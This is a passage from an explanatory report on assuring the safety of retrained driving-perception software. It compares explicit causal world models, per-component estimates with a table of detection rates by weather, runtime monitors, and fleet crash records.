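For example, suppose the shuttle's detector misses 4 per cent of pedestrians by day and 6 per cent at dusk, and a fifth of all pedestrians appear at dusk. The overall miss rate is 4.4 per cent. After retraining, it misses 2 per cent by day and 9 per cent at dusk, for an overall rate of 3.4 per cent. The new version is better on average, but the difference between dusk and day has grown from 2 percentage points to 7. If the operator set the shuttle's speed limit at dusk using the old difference, the limit may now be too high.

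Findings about other parts of the system may still hold after the detector's software changes. New software does not change how tyres grip wet paving or how snow affects the light. But the tracker may fail if the new detector leaves longer gaps between detections than the old one. Pedestrians can also change their behaviour once they notice that the shuttle drives differently.

The best check is to run both versions on the same stored images, much as Espindle and colleagues compared two versions of TCAS on the same encounters. Engineers can then find the people whom only the new version misses and look for what they have in common. They can also repeat the tests behind each causal claim in the safety case and withdraw the claims that no longer hold. Neither check covers situations missing from the stored images and tests.

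*Towards Safe World Models* points out that driving software trained on drives simulated by a world model can retain the model's errors even when it no longer consults the model. Engineers who correct the world model therefore also have to examine, and perhaps retrain, the software that was trained with it.

### The disagreement over remedies

Some researchers want explicit models that people can inspect. Zou (2026), in *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, argues that prediction and safety assurance have different aims. An assessor needs to know how risk changes when, for example, visibility gets worse, and under what conditions the safety claim is no longer valid. Zou and colleagues at the University of York intend their structural causal world models to make such assumptions and limits explicit, since learned models usually leave them unstated.

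Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, originally planned a more ambitious version of this idea. A computer would prove that an AI system's behaviour meets a safety specification within an explicit mathematical model of the world. Such a proof applies to the real world only as far as the model is accurate.

The case for explicit models rests mainly on argument and worked examples. Peper and colleagues provide a rigorous demonstration, but only for very simple systems. Herd and colleagues doubt that engineers can build and maintain a sound statistical model of a whole vehicle, and prefer to estimate the performance of each learned component separately in each situation. Their results for detecting people show that a single average can hide differences in performance between situations.

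| Situation | People detected | People missed | Estimated detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% |
| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% |

This evidence comes from real images, and an operator could act on it by keeping vehicles off the road in fog at dawn until there is more data. With only 22 people in that group, the true rate could be anywhere from about 10 to 44 per cent. Finer situations would make the shortage worse, since ten yes-or-no conditions give 1,024 combinations, with an average of 24 people in each. The estimates also depend on labelling the weather correctly. They show where the detector does badly but not why, so an engineer could not tell from the table whether fog lights would help.

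Other researchers emphasize monitoring the vehicle as it drives. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance feed live measurements of conditions such as rain, fog and light into their Bayesian network, which updates the confidence in the parking system's object detector. Ma and colleagues propose that a world model should pass its predictions and their uncertainties to a separate safety filter, which can change or reject a planned action. A monitor can respond to conditions that engineers did not expect on a particular route, but only if it measures them. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that better calibration of the probabilities will not reveal a hazard that the model leaves out. The published support for such monitors is a parking case study and a proposal, so it does not yet show how many collisions they would prevent.

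Advocates of end-to-end testing can point to much stronger evidence about outcomes. Waymo's fleet has had far fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark, and counting those crashes does not require a causal model of its networks. For a release that has already driven many millions of miles in a city, this crash record is better evidence of safety there than any of the models above. The record is much less useful when the company must decide whether a retrained version can replace that release and carry passengers. That decision has to rely on simulations, stored images and the company's understanding of what changed.
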